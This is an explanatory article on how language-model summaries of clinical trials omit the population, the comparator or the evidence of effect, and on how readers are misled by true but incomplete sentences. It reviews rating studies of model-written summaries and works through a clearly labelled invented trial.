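# How language-model summaries of clinical trials leave out the population, the comparator and the evidence of effect

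## What a trial result consists of and what a summary has to keep

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can summarise a medical research report in a few plain sentences. Many of the reports that guide treatment describe randomised controlled trials (RCTs), which assign people by chance to a treatment or an alternative and compare what happens to each group. The result of an RCT is how much the treatment changed a particular outcome, in a particular population, compared with a particular alternative. Language models sometimes leave out one of these parts, and readers can then draw a wrong conclusion even though every sentence in the summary is true.

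### Why a result is a difference between groups

When a patient gets better after taking a new drug, the drug may have worked, but the patient might also have recovered without it, or recovered faster on something else. Nobody can go back and treat the same patient differently to find out. *The ethics of clinical trials* describes this difficulty as a missing counterfactual, meaning the course of events that would have followed if the same patient had gone untreated.

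Trials compare treated patients with a control group, people who get a placebo, another drug, a different dose or nothing at all over the same period. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) lists what besides the treatment can change how patients fare: the natural course of the disease, the expectations of patients and observers, and other treatments. These act on both groups, so subtracting one group's outcomes from the other's should cancel them out and leave the effect of the treatment.

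They cancel only if the groups are alike to begin with. The editors' summary of *Does Random Treatment Assignment Cause Harm to Research Participants?* gives the example of a test that would be unfair because the treatment group were all elderly men and the control group all young women. Researchers could fix that by matching the groups on age and sex, but they cannot match on things they have not measured. Assigning patients by chance stops anyone from steering certain patients towards a certain treatment, and it tends to balance the groups on both known and unknown factors. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes this as usually the most important advantage of randomising. It adds that randomising lets statisticians work out how easily luck alone could produce a given difference, and can make it easier to keep patients and staff unaware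 of who is getting which treatment (blinding). Luck can still put more of the sicker patients in one group, so every trial result carries some uncertainty.

A trial's result is a comparison between groups, so one group's figure is not enough. *CONSORT for Reporting Randomized Controlled Trials in Journal and Conference Abstracts* (Hopewell, Clarke and colleagues, 2008) quotes a trial in Senegal of a strategy to help tuberculosis patients keep to their treatment. Treatment succeeded for 682 of 778 patients (88%) in the intervention group and 563 of 744 (76%) in the control group. Most of the patients in the intervention group would probably have done well anyway, and the strategy added about 12 percentage points. With the same 88% in the intervention group, there would have been no sign of an effect if the control group had also reached 88%, and the strategy would have looked harmful if the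 control group had reached 95%.

### The four elements of the question

Doctors and researchers commonly break a trial's question into population, intervention, comparator and outcome (PICO). *FACTPICO* (Joseph, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a collection of expert ratings of trial summaries by language models, attaches "critical descriptors" to each element, which are the characteristics a reader needs to understand the study.

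| Element | What it is | Example | Critical descriptors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | The kind of people in the trial | Men with diabetes | Their demographics and their specific condition |
| Intervention | The treatment under test | Aspirin | The reader can see that it is the intervention and can tell it from the comparator |
| Comparator | The alternative that the trial sets against the intervention | Placebo | The reader can see that it is the thing compared against and can tell it from the intervention |
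| Outcome | What the researchers measured | Duration of headache | The primary outcomes, without which no conclusion is possible |

The descriptors for the intervention and the comparator cover how the two relate, so naming both drugs is not enough. One abstract in FACTPICO describes a trial that compared dexamethasone plus diclofenac with diclofenac alone for pain after the removal of third molars. The summary by Llama-2, a model Meta released in 2023, described the study as comparing how well the two medicines "worked together". It includes both drug names, but a reader would not guess from that sentence that everyone got diclofenac and that the trial tested whether adding dexamethasone helped.

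The details of a trial's population set the limits of its finding. The Senegal trial enrolled patients older than 15 with newly diagnosed pulmonary tuberculosis, confirmed by a sputum smear, at 16 government district health centres. "Tuberculosis patients" describes them correctly, but the term also includes children and people whose earlier treatment failed, and the trial did not test the strategy on either group.

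Outcomes can also be confused with findings. An outcome is what the researchers measured, and a finding is what they learned about it. In the FACTPICO guidelines, "duration of headache" is an outcome, while the discovery that a drug shortened headaches is a finding. A summary can therefore contain all four PICO elements and still leave out the finding. For example, "Researchers gave adults with migraine either aspirin or a placebo and measured how long their headaches lasted" includes the population, intervention, comparator and outcome, but the reader can't tell whether aspirin worked. For this reason, Joseph and colleagues had their experts rate the findings separately from the four elements.

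### Evidence of effect

The missing part is the evidence of effect, which is what the trial found about the difference between the groups. This includes the direction and size of the difference, its uncertainty and, by convention, whether it is statistically significant.

A second trial that Hopewell and colleagues reprint in the 2025 guide compared early treatment with delayed, selective treatment in newborns. The outcome was death or dependence on oxygen at the baby's original due date. This was less common with early treatment, occurring in 429 of 1,344 babies (31.9%), compared with 514 of 1,346 in the delayed group (38.2%).

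The risk difference is one percentage minus the other, here 31.9 − 38.2 = −6.3 percentage points, or about six fewer bad outcomes for every hundred babies. The relative risk, also called the risk ratio, is one percentage divided by the other, here 31.9 / 38.2 = 0.84, so early treatment cut the risk by about 16%. A difference of 0 or a ratio of 1 means that the groups did equally well. Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024) explain in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect* that whether a higher or lower value is better depends on the outcome and on which group comes first in the comparison. The newborns' ratio of 0.84 is a good result because it measures a bad outcome, while the Senegal trial's ratio of 1.18, after statistical adjustment, is good because it measures successful treatment. Readers therefore need to know the comparator and the outcome to interpret either number.

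Trial reports should give both the relative and the absolute reduction when the outcome is a yes-or-no event. According to the 2025 CONSORT guide, clinicians and lay people tend to overestimate a benefit when they see only the relative figure. For example, if the risk in the delayed group had been 1 in 1,000 instead of 38 in 100, the same 16% reduction would have spared about one baby in 6,000.

Any estimate from a limited number of patients could have come out somewhat differently, and the 95% confidence interval expresses how much. For the newborns, the interval runs from −9.9 to −2.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with between about three and ten fewer bad outcomes per hundred. Strictly, the 95% means that if researchers repeated the trial endlessly and computed an interval each time, 95% of those intervals would contain the true effect, provided the assumptions behind the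 calculation hold. *Fundamental Statistics* warns that this is not the same as a 95% chance that the true effect lies inside one particular interval.

Statisticians call a result statistically significant when a difference that large would seldom arise by chance if the treatments were equally good. At the usual 5% threshold, a result is significant if its 95% interval excludes the "no difference" value. The newborns' interval excludes 0, so the result is significant.

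A result that is not statistically significant does not show that a treatment fails. In another trial from the 2025 guide, 23% of patients under usual care after an operation had moderate to severe pain at six months, against 17% of those who did an exercise programme. The odds ratio (like the relative risk, but computed from odds) was 1.42 for usual care against exercise, with an interval from 0.72 to 2.84. That range includes 1, which would mean no difference, but it also includes the possibility that usual care nearly triples the odds of lasting pain. "The trial found no significant difference at six months" would be a fair summary, but the data do not support "exercise does not reduce pain".

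### What a short report of a trial has to contain

Researchers were summarizing trials long before language models existed, and they have agreed on what a summary must keep. Their agreement, the Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials (CONSORT), dates from 1996, and many medical journals endorse it. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current version, a 30-item checklist that replaces the 2010 one. One item calls for an abstract that gives a structured summary of the trial's design, methods, results and conclusions, and the explanatory guide specifies what the abstract should contain.

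Several entries on that list match the parts described above. The abstract should give the eligibility criteria for participants, the settings of the trial, and the intervention and comparator intended for each group. For this last entry, the 2008 version of the list had only "interventions intended for each group", with no separate mention of the comparator. The abstract should also name the primary outcome and, for that outcome, report a result for each group and the estimated effect size with its precision, such as a relative risk with its confidence interval. The other entries cover the objectives, trial design, method of randomisation, blinding, numbers of people randomised and analysed, harms, conclusions, registration and funding.

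All of this can fit in a short text. *Writing up your clinical trial report for a scientific journal* reports preliminary work by the CONSORT group showing that every item on the abstract checklist fits within 250 to 300 words. A model with a similar allowance has enough room, though one that has to write three sentences for a patient will have to choose which items to include.

Real abstracts often fall short of the standard. In *Assessing the reporting quality of adult neuro-oncology protocols, abstracts, and trials*, 36 abstracts of brain-cancer trials met an average of 75.3% of the items in an earlier version of the checklist, and all of them reported the interventions and the estimated effect properly. Abstracts of trials of gum treatment and heart disease did far worse in *Reporting quality and spin in abstracts of randomized clinical trials*. None satisfied more than 9 of 15 items,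 none met the standard for describing participants, and only three met it for the main result. Both samples are small and come from narrow specialities, so they are weak evidence about medicine as a whole. When a model summarizes an abstract that omits the comparator, the omission in the summary comes from the abstract.

### How a model comes to summarise a trial

A user gives the model an instruction and a source text to summarise, usually the abstract. Joseph and colleagues used abstracts because they are always publicly accessible and typically include the key results. Laï-king and Paroubek (2025), in *Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models*, also chose abstracts, because many full articles require subscriptions that even some doctors lack.

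Instructions to summarize a trial tend to be casual. For FACTPICO, researchers imitated the way members of the public would use a chatbot. They told GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, that a fifth grader had asked what the passage meant, requested a summary in plain language, and in some cases added "Make it short." The prompt included no example summary and did not mention populations or comparators. The abstracts averaged about 344 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) and GPT-4's summaries about 163, so the model had to choose what to leave out to cut the length by roughly half.

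Patients are the most obvious readers of such summaries, because trial reports assume training that most people do not have. Clinicians have the problem of volume, and Joseph and colleagues call it impractical for them to keep up with all the new evidence and pass it on. A health newsletter writer can use these summaries to cover a dozen trials in an afternoon, and one faulty summary then reaches thousands of people. Few of these readers will go back to the trial report, because they turned to the summary to avoid reading it. Hopewell and colleagues noted in 2008 that health workers in some parts of the world already had easy access only to the abstract and might base decisions on that alone.

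### Omission, hallucination and overgeneralisation

A summary can go wrong in three main ways. A hallucination is content that the source does not support. An overgeneralisation is a claim broader than the one in the source, such as a statement about all adults when the trial enrolled only men with diabetes. An omission is information in the source that the summary leaves out.

Omission, overgeneralisation and unsupported claims can occur together in one sentence. Another FACTPICO abstract describes a study of whether the drug raloxifene protects the bones of diabetes-prone rats. Llama-2 wrote, "Raloxifene is a medicine that can help prevent diabetes from causing weak bones." This omits the rats, so the claim seems to apply to people, which is an overgeneralisation. It also presents what the study set out to test as a finding, which the quoted passage does not support. The experts classified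 this as a non-factual addition, under the heading "jumping to conclusions".

Some added content is acceptable, because a plain language summary, written for readers without medical training, has to explain things that the source leaves unexplained. For example, Llama-2 replaced "third molars" with "wisdom teeth", a phrase that does not appear in the quoted source, and the experts accepted it as correct.

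Any summary has to leave things out. An omission distorts the result when it changes what a reader would conclude about whether a treatment works, for whom, or compared with what. A summary of the Senegal trial can omit the registration number without misleading a patient, but if it omits the control group's 76%, the patient will probably credit the strategy with the whole 88%.

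## How a summary made of true sentences misleads

A patient who credits the Senegal strategy with the whole 88% has not read anything false. The mistake comes afterwards, when the patient fills in the missing half of the comparison. Any part of a trial's result can go missing like this, and the argument from true sentences to a false conclusion has four steps:

1. A trial's finding is a relation among a population, an intervention, a comparator and an outcome. Replacing any one of them gives a different finding, which may be false.
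2. If a summary leaves out one of the four, or leaves out what the researchers found, its sentences are compatible with several different findings.
3. A reader with a decision to make needs one of those findings, and gets it by filling the gap with a default.
4. If the default is wrong, the reader now believes something false, even though every sentence in the summary is true.

Readers may fill the gaps in a summary with their own assumptions. Without a comparator, they may assume that untreated patients would have stayed the same. Without a population, they may think of people like themselves. If a summary names an outcome but not its result, they may assume the treatment worked. *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks* (Farmer, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on decision-making in which people often inferred plausible values for information that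 a problem left out. This supports the general claim that readers fill gaps, but the evidence for each particular assumption is uneven, and most of it concerns the size of the effect.

A sentence can leave out the comparator and still be grammatically complete, so the reader gets no warning that it is missing. "Anna is taller" makes people ask "than whom?", but nothing in "52% of patients had relief from pain" prompts them to ask "compared with what?"

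### Why readers do not look for the gap

If a woman with three children tells a stranger, "I have two children," her statement is literally true, since anyone with three children also has two. The stranger will still conclude that she has exactly two, because people with three normally say three.

The philosopher Paul Grice explained inferences of this kind in "Logic and Conversation" (1975). People in a conversation assume that they are cooperating with each other. Cooperating includes giving as much information as the purpose of the conversation requires and no more, which Grice called the maxim of quantity. Because listeners expect speakers to follow this maxim, they draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out.

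A patient who asks a chatbot whether a drug relieves pain, and reads that 52% of patients had relief, can reason in the same way. If patients on a placebo had done almost as well, that would have been the most important thing to mention, so presumably they did much worse. This inference relies on the writer being careful, and it is a bad one when the text has dropped the placebo group for no good reason. The "no more" half of the maxim makes the problem worse, because a short answer looks like the work of someone who has already sorted the important facts from the unimportant ones.

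A half-truth is a true statement that misleads through what it leaves out. In the usual examples, the speaker knows what is missing, as when a seller mentions the new roof but not that the cellar floods. The buyer would draw the same conclusion if the seller had forgotten the cellar, so a half-truth can mislead without anyone intending it. US law on drug advertising also requires more than true sentences. According to FDA's *Completed Research Projects*, a list of the agency's studies of drug promotion, companies' promotional material must be truthful and non-misleading, and must also reveal the facts that are material to what it presents.

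A simpler explanation is that the missing fact never occurs to readers, so they infer nothing from its absence. Allard and Clavien (2023), in *Nudging accurate scientific communication*, cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's phrase for this, "What you see is all there is". The remedy depends on which explanation is right. A general warning that the writer is unreliable should make readers more careful if they are trusting the writer's selection, but it will do little if the missing fact never occurs to them. In that case, someone has to name the fact.

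### One invented trial and three true summaries

In a hypothetical trial, researchers recruit 800 people with a severe form of a chronic joint disease and randomly assign 400 to a new drug and 400 to a placebo for a year. They record who gets pain relief and who has a severe flare, a sudden worsening that needs hospital treatment.

| Outcome (invented data) | Drug | Placebo | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
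|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relief from pain | 208 of 400 (52%) | 196 of 400 (49%) | +3 points | −3.9 to 9.9 |
| Severe flare | 32 of 400 (8%) | 56 of 400 (14%) | −6 points | −10.3 to −1.7 |

Only the difference in flares is statistically significant, though a benefit for pain of up to about ten points remains possible. With six fewer flares per hundred people, doctors would have to treat about 17 people for a year to prevent one flare (100 divided by 6), a figure called the number needed to treat.

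The following summary leaves out the comparator: "In a trial of 800 people with severe joint disease, 52% of those who took the drug had relief from their pain." In the same trial, 196 people on the placebo also had relief, only 12 fewer than on the drug, and the drug may not have caused even that difference. A reader who sees only the summary and assumes that nobody gets better without treatment will conclude that the drug relieves pain in half of patients.

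Another summary keeps the comparator and the result but drops the word "severe" from its description of the patients' disease: "In a trial of 800 people with joint disease, 8% of those on the drug had a severe flare, against 14% on a placebo." A reader with mild disease will probably take 14% as their own risk. Suppose their risk is really 1% a year. In the trial, the drug cut the risk to 8/14 of the risk on placebo, a relative risk of 0.57. If the same relative risk holds in mild disease, the drug would lower this reader's risk from 1% to about 0.57%. Doctors would have to treat about 233 such people to prevent one severe flare, and all of them would bear the drug's cost and side effects.

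The figure of 233 assumes that the relative reduction also holds in mild disease, although the trial enrolled nobody with mild disease. Sorensen, Gyrd-Hansen and colleagues (2008) note in *Laypersons' understanding of relative risk reductions* that relative reductions are more stable across groups of patients than absolute ones, so the calculation is reasonable as a rough guide. People with mild disease may also think a generic sentence such as "the drug prevents flares in joint disease" applies to them, and it gives them no numbers to check.

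The last summary contains all four PICO elements: "Researchers compared the drug with a placebo in 800 people with severe joint disease, looking at pain relief and severe flares. The drug reduced severe flares from 14% to 8%." It lists pain relief as an outcome but omits the result. A reader whose main problem is pain may assume that the drug relieved it too. Researchers sometimes play down a disappointing result in a similar way when they report a trial. This is one form of spin, which is reporting that makes a result look more favourable than the data show.

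An FDA experiment completed in 2015 tested something close to this last mistake. Some of the printed drug advertisements it used included information about the disease as well as the drug. FDA found that this could lead people to think the drug dealt with consequences of the disease that it wasn't approved for, apparently just because the advertisement mentioned them near the drug.

Omissions can also hide a benefit. "The drug was no better than a placebo at relieving pain" accurately reports half of the invented trial's results, but a patient who read only that might turn down a drug that lowers the risk of a hospital stay.

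### Which omissions matter

Every summary leaves things out, and the definition of a distorting omission can be used to test which omissions mislead. A reviewer first writes down what a reader would conclude from the summary alone about whether the treatment works, for whom, and compared with what. The reviewer then adds an omitted fact and checks whether any of the three conclusions changes.

If the invented trial took place at 23 hospitals, a summary could harmlessly omit that number, because learning it would not change a reader's view of the drug. Learning the placebo group's 49% would change the reader's answer to "does it relieve pain?" from "yes, in half of patients" to "not clearly". Adding "severe" would change the answer to "for whom?", and adding the result for pain would correct the belief that the drug helped with both problems.

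Whether an omission misleads can depend on the reader. A summary that drops "severe" doesn't mislead a patient with severe disease, who will assume the trial studied similar people and be right. A doctor summarising a trial for one patient can therefore leave out what that patient would correctly assume. A model writing for a newsletter or a public website has a more varied audience, so the sensible standard is to include a detail if omitting it would change the conclusion for any sizeable group of likely readers.

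If a summary gives the 8% and the 14% but leaves out the confidence interval, readers will still conclude correctly that the drug reduces flares, but they will be too sure about how much. The interval is compatible with a number needed to treat from about 10 to 59. That range hardly matters for a cheap drug with few side effects, but for an expensive or unpleasant one, where the true number falls could determine whether the drug is worth taking.

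Lack of space is a weak excuse for leaving out the population, the comparator or the evidence of effect. This sentence covers all three in 33 words: "In 800 people with severe joint disease, the drug did not clearly relieve pain better than a placebo (52% against 49%), but fewer people on it had a severe flare (8% against 14%)." The FDA was similarly strict in its 2014 draft guidance on drug advertising in very short online messages, such as search advertisements. It said that a company claiming a benefit should put risk information in the same message, however tight the character limit.

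Adding a link to the full details is probably not enough. In four experiments that FDA completed in 2022, people saw short online drug messages with a link to more information about risks, and few clicked it on first viewing. They were more likely to recognise the drug's main risk afterwards if the message itself had included it. The experiments concerned side effects rather than comparators or populations, but there is no obvious reason why readers would be more likely to click a link to find the placebo rate.

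### What readers conclude when a number is missing

Researchers have removed information about effects from news stories, advertisements and doctors' advice, then measured what people believed. None of the experiments below used text written by a language model, but they are relevant to the third step of the argument because readers have to infer the same missing information whoever wrote the text.

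The clearest evidence that people assume by default that an intervention works comes from *A Practical Significance Bias in Laypeople's Evaluation of Scientific Findings* (2024), led by Audrey Michal of the University of Michigan. In two online studies, 800 US adults read media reports about expensive interventions and judged whether to adopt them. The reports described a small difference between groups, a large one, or one of unstated size. People who did not see the size endorsed the interventions as readily as people who saw a large difference, and more readily than people who saw a small one. When the size was given, people on average adjusted their judgements to it. Those with weak number skills were more likely to act on small effects, even after being prompted to think about whether the effect was meaningful.

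An experiment that FDA planned in 2010 would test the effect of leaving out the placebo rate more directly. FDA's *Supporting Statement B* (2010) describes advertisements for a fictitious painkiller, Milarix, to be shown to people with chronic pain. Every version states that 30 in 100 people had less pain on the drug. Some versions add that 20 in 100 had less pain without it, some add that only 3 in 100 did, and some give no figure for people without the drug. The agency saw three possible outcomes. People might use the placebo rate properly and rate the drug higher when the difference is large. They might treat any placebo figure as a sign of good science and ignore its value, or they might ignore the figure altogether. The document contains no results, but the design suits the question because it varies only the placebo rate, which the "52%" summary leaves out.

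Two randomised trials tested a "drug facts box", which gives the outcomes with and without a drug. According to Pharmacy Times, everyone in these trials saw two real drug advertisements. The control group's advertisements came with the usual page of small print, called the brief summary, and the other group's came with the box instead. One trial included a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, that reduced the absolute risk of death by less than one percentage point. HealthDay's *Ads Featuring 'Drug Facts Box' Help Educate Consumers* reports that 72% of the people with the box identified this benefit correctly, against 9% of the control group. In the control group, 65% overestimated it at least tenfold.

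That is a very large error, in the direction the argument predicts. But the box gave figures for the treated group as well as the comparator, in a clearer format than the small print, so the trials cannot show how much of the improvement came from adding the comparator.

Other experiments left out the baseline risk, which is the risk people run without the treatment. In the invented trial, this number makes the difference between treating 17 people to prevent one flare and treating 233. Farmer and colleagues ran their experiment on the BBC News website in March 2019, using a real story about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment, a slight decline in memory and thinking. One version reported that roughly 9 in 100 people who ate plenty of mushrooms received the diagnosis, compared with 19 in 100 who ate few. The other gave only the relative figure, a 50% lower chance. The website assigned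 readers to a version at random where their browser settings allowed it, and 1,093 of them completed a survey.

Of the people who had seen only "50%", 189 estimated the two underlying risks. Their median guesses were 17 and 9 in 100, very close to the true values. But 97% of these readers were wrong, and their typical guess of the risk for people who ate few mushrooms was off by 11 in 100, more than half of the true value. Farmer and colleagues attribute the good medians to a "wisdom of the crowd" effect, in which high and low guesses cancel out. This effect doesn't help an individual patient reading alone. Readers of the other version were typically exactly right, but they only had to recall numbers they had just seen, so some advantage was inevitable.

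People who read the version without the baseline risk rated the story just as easy to understand as the other readers did. Their ratings dropped only if they were first asked to estimate the underlying risks. They seem not to have noticed that the number was missing until they were asked about it, although readers who trusted the BBC to include whatever mattered might have given the same ratings. The participants were volunteers, older and better educated than the general public, and the story was about an observational study rather than a trial.

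A Danish experiment also found that people feel no less informed without the baseline risk, and it casts doubt on whether restoring that number would solve the problem. Interviewers asked 1,519 people aged 40 or over to imagine that their doctor had told them they had a slightly increased risk of a heart attack. The doctor offered a drug that would cut the risk by a randomly assigned percentage between 10% and 60%. About half of the participants also learned that 10 in 1,000 patients like them would die of a heart attack within three years, so they could work out that the drug would prevent between one and six deaths per 1,000 people.

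Sorensen and colleagues found that telling people the baseline risk made almost no difference to whether they accepted a drug. Of those who were told it, 57% accepted, compared with 58% of those who were not. In both groups, 24% reported some difficulty understanding the size of the effect. People also paid little attention to the percentage by which the drug cut the risk. When the cut was 10%, 49% accepted the drug, and when it was 60%, about 60% did.

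One possible reason is that "slightly increased risk" already suggested something like 1%, so people who weren't given the number lost little information. Another is that the Danish participants had to do arithmetic, combining a percentage reduction with a risk per thousand, whereas readers of the drug facts box saw the outcomes with and without the drug side by side. If the arithmetic is the explanation, a summary should give both groups' results so that readers don't have to calculate one of them.

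The wording of a benefit also sways doctors. *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better than talking about change in risk* describes a survey in which general practitioners imagined being patients. In one group, 68% (90 of 132) said they would take a medication that would halve their risk of dying from cardiovascular disease over ten years. In another, only 18% (25 of 136) said they would when the same benefit was described as a rise from 98% to 99% in their chance of avoiding such a death.

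The two questions differ in baseline risk, and one is about dying while the other is about staying alive. An earlier study that Farmer and colleagues recount separates the two differences. In that study, 94% of doctors judged a new drug effective when they saw the relative reduction in deaths, 68% when they saw the same benefit as an absolute reduction in deaths, and 52% when they saw it as an absolute increase in survival. Switching from relative to absolute figures therefore made more difference than switching from deaths to survival. An FDA review of 29 studies, completed in 2017, also found that prescribers tended to favour drugs whose effects they saw in relative terms, but it warned that the evidence came from convenience samples and weak study designs.

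People do care about control groups. In two online experiments, Allard and Clavien asked 2,425 people to imagine that they were journalists choosing between two studies with opposite results. In one pair, the first study gave a blood pressure drug to all 200 participants, while the second gave the drug to half of its 40 participants and a placebo to the rest. Across the experiments, people strongly preferred to report randomised studies, although they were also biased towards positive results. The descriptions let them see which study had a control group. Someone who reads "52% of patients had relief" has no second study to compare it with, and no phrase such as "all participants were given the drug" to show that anything is missing.

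### Why readers' approval does not reveal omissions

Asking readers whether they like a summary is a poor way to find out whether it is complete if they seldom notice what is missing. Two randomised comparisons of summaries written by people and by ChatGPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, relied largely on such questions. Both used systematic reviews from Cochrane, an international organisation. Each review gathers and assesses the available trials on a medical question and comes with a plain language summary.

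Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker (2025), in *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, gave the model the abstracts of 18 recent reviews of treatments, with a long prompt based on Cochrane's guidance. They compared its summaries with those the reviews' authors had published. The study was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new option is worse than the existing one by more than a fixed margin, here one point on a ten-point scale. Thirteen assessors rated the 36 summaries without knowing who had written them. Eleven were laypeople. The other two were co-authors of the study who belonged to a Cochrane editorial group, and they also scored each summary against a ten-item checklist.

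| Measure | ChatGPT-4o | Human authors |
|---|---|---|
| How well it informs the reader (median, 1 to 10) | 9 | 8 |
| Ease of reading (median, 1 to 10) | 10 | 8 |
| Level of detail (median, 1 to 10) | 9 | 8 |
| Assessors who would submit it as it stood | 64% | 36% |
| Checklist: sufficiently summarises the results | 94% | 61% |
| Checklist: sufficiently describes the limits of the evidence | 64% | 36% |

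The model did better on all of these measures. The comparison may have favoured it, because its prompt followed the guidance behind the checklist, and Ágústsdóttir and colleagues could not be sure that the human authors had followed the same guidance. Still, the low scores for the human summaries show that people write incomplete summaries too.

The ratings are much weaker evidence about omissions. The published method doesn't mention assessors comparing a summary with its source abstract. An assessor who received the sentence about 52% of patients could fairly call it clear, informative and suitably detailed. The checklist helps somewhat, because an editor who knows that a review should have a limitations section will notice if it is missing. But an assessor who sees results for flares can't tell from the summary alone that the source also had a result for pain.

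Several early versions of the researchers' prompt led the model to leave out content, invent it or change its meaning. The researchers revised the prompt until the output seemed accurate and complete. The scores therefore apply to a model given a carefully revised prompt, and people who type "summarise this for me" may get worse summaries.

The other comparison tested patients rather than assessors. According to its registry entry, reproduced on the website Syfrah, the trial aimed to find out whether AI summaries and the original Cochrane summaries differ in how well patients understand the results and in whether they intend to follow the recommendations. Between October 2025 and February 2026, 133 patients with non-metastatic breast cancer at the University Hospital of Split in Croatia read Croatian summaries of two reviews, one about exercise during treatment and the other about psychological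 support. The double-blind trial randomly assigned 67 patients to the original summaries and 66 to summaries by ChatGPT-4o.

The main outcome was how strongly patients intended to take up the exercise or the psychological support, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers also measured comprehension, trust, clarity and confidence in the decision, and found no statistically significant overall difference on any of these. They also tested whether any difference was small enough to ignore. The results supported equivalence for intention, comprehension, trust and clarity, but not for confidence, which was higher with the AI summary of the psychological review. They chose these equivalence tests after the trial, so the tests are less convincing than ones planned in advance.

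This is reassuring for patients choosing between the two summaries, but it doesn't show whether either one left out something important. Two summaries that both omit the comparator could produce equal intentions, and in Michal's experiments the reports without an effect size did as well as those with a large effect. A patient can also understand every word of a summary without knowing what it leaves out. To detect an omission, someone has to compare the summary with its source, or ask readers what they concluded and check their answers against the trial's findings.

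Even when readers rate a summary's completeness directly, their ratings may reflect something else. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), Akpinar, Avula and colleagues asked 69 people with expertise in machine learning to rate abstracts of research papers. The papers' authors had written some of the abstracts, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, had written or edited the others. One quality participants rated was comprehensiveness, including whether the abstract clearly summarized the results. These ratings varied with whether participants believed a language model had been involved, which they could not reliably tell. That belief doesn't change what an abstract contains, so the ratings must partly reflect readers' attitudes to AI.

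Readers may prefer a summary that leaves out caveats to a complete one. *A very first clue on the subject* describes focus groups that discussed German plain language summaries of psychological research. Many participants liked to see funding and conflicts of interest, but some laypeople were disappointed or mistrustful when a summary mentioned a possible bias that limited the results. On reading that more studies were needed, one of them thought, "great, I can't rely on that at all".

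## How often each element is lost

Researchers have checked several hundred summaries of trials against their sources, one element at a time. Nearly all the summaries were written by models released in 2022 and 2023. When told only to summarise, models of that period left out or garbled the comparison groups in about a quarter of summaries and the population in about one in twelve. Researchers who asked the question differently got quite different rates, partly because they disagreed about what counts as losing an element.

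### A count under a bare prompt

Trial Files is a newsletter for doctors in general internal medicine. A language model writes its trial summaries from the abstracts, and a clinician checks them before publication. To test the model without that check, Zorcic, Bartsch and colleagues (*Trial Files*, 2026) drew 96 trial abstracts at random and gave each one to the model with the instruction "Summarize this abstract". One reviewer compared every summary with its abstract and marked a characteristic as accurate only if it was present and correct.

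| Characteristic | Present and correct | Lost or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Patient population | 91.7% | 8.3% |
| Primary outcome | 84.4% | 15.6% |
| Comparison groups | 75.8% | 24.2% |
| Blinding | 59.7% | 40.3% |
| Study phase | 54.5% | 45.5% |
| Sample size | 44.8% | 55.2% |

Readers can most easily do without the characteristics at the bottom of the table. Someone who never learns that a trial enrolled 800 people will usually still draw the right conclusion about whether the drug works, though perhaps with too much or too little confidence. Losing the comparison groups is more serious. With only 96 trials, the 75.8% retention rate has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 66% to 83%, so the true rate of loss could be between one in six and one in three.

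These figures combine omissions with errors, and the paper doesn't separate them. A summary that left out the placebo group and one that named the wrong comparator would both count against the 75.8%. No second person reviewed a sample of the summaries, so we don't know how far two reviewers would have agreed. The reviewer also didn't score the findings, which are what most readers are looking for, so the study gives no rate for the evidence of effect.

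The paper appeared in August 2026, but the models it tested are much older. Zorcic and colleagues write that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model from 2023, produced all the summaries between June 2023 and March 2025. But they also say the newsletter used two other OpenAI models in that period, text-davinci-003 until October 2023 and GPT-4o mini from February 2025. It is unclear how many of the 96 summaries came from each model. The figures are also for a bare prompt, and a longer prompt that named the elements to report did much better.

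### Ratings of how well each element survived

In a yes-or-no count, a lenient reviewer would give "people" the same score as "adults with newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes." FACTPICO's expert ratings, introduced earlier, use a finer scale.

Joseph and colleagues used a dataset of trial reports in which other researchers had marked the passages that state results. They excluded abstracts that already had a human-written plain language summary in PubMed, since those summaries might have been in the models' training data, and sampled 115 of the rest. GPT-4, Llama-2 and Alpaca (a small model that Stanford researchers released in 2023) each summarised all 115, producing 345 summaries.

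The raters were two medical students in their fifth year who had experience of judging simplified texts. For each of the four PICO elements they chose one of these scores and wrote a short reason for it:

- 4: the summary mentions the element and describes it accurately
- 3: it mentions the element, but somewhat inaccurately or vaguely
- 2: it mentions the element, but with severe inaccuracies or without critical descriptors
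- 1: the element is missing

For each result that the dataset had marked in the abstract, they judged whether the summary gave it accurately (4), vaguely or slightly inaccurately (3), inaccurately (2) or not at all (1). If a trial had a good result for pain and a poor one for side effects, a summary that gave the first accurately and left out the second would get a 4 and a 1.

| Element | GPT-4 | Llama-2 | Alpaca | Agreement between raters |
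|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 3.12 | 2.71 | 3.30 | 0.56 |
| Intervention | 3.52 | 3.40 | 3.70 | 0.80 |
| Comparator | 3.20 | 2.70 | 3.42 | 0.73 |
| Outcome | 3.56 | 3.41 | 3.77 | 0.60 |
| Findings | 3.25 | 2.80 | 3.46 | 0.47 |

All three models scored higher on the intervention and the outcome than on the population, the comparator and the findings. The gap was widest for Llama-2, at 0.6 of a point or more. A typical summary was fairly reliable about which treatment the researchers tested and what they measured, but less reliable about who the patients were, what the treatment was compared with and what the trial found.

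Scores are harder to compare between models than between elements, because each model had its own prompt. GPT-4 was asked to write for a fifth grader. Llama-2's prompt also mentioned a fifth grader, but it was worded as though the user had already rephrased the passage and the model only had to continue. Alpaca was asked to rewrite the abstract for people who aren't native speakers of English. It mostly kept the abstract's wording and deleted some of it. That helps avoid mistakes but is a poor way to write for patients, so Alpaca's high scores don't show that it was the best of the three models. Each model's prompt was the same for every element, so its comparator and intervention scores can be compared fairly.

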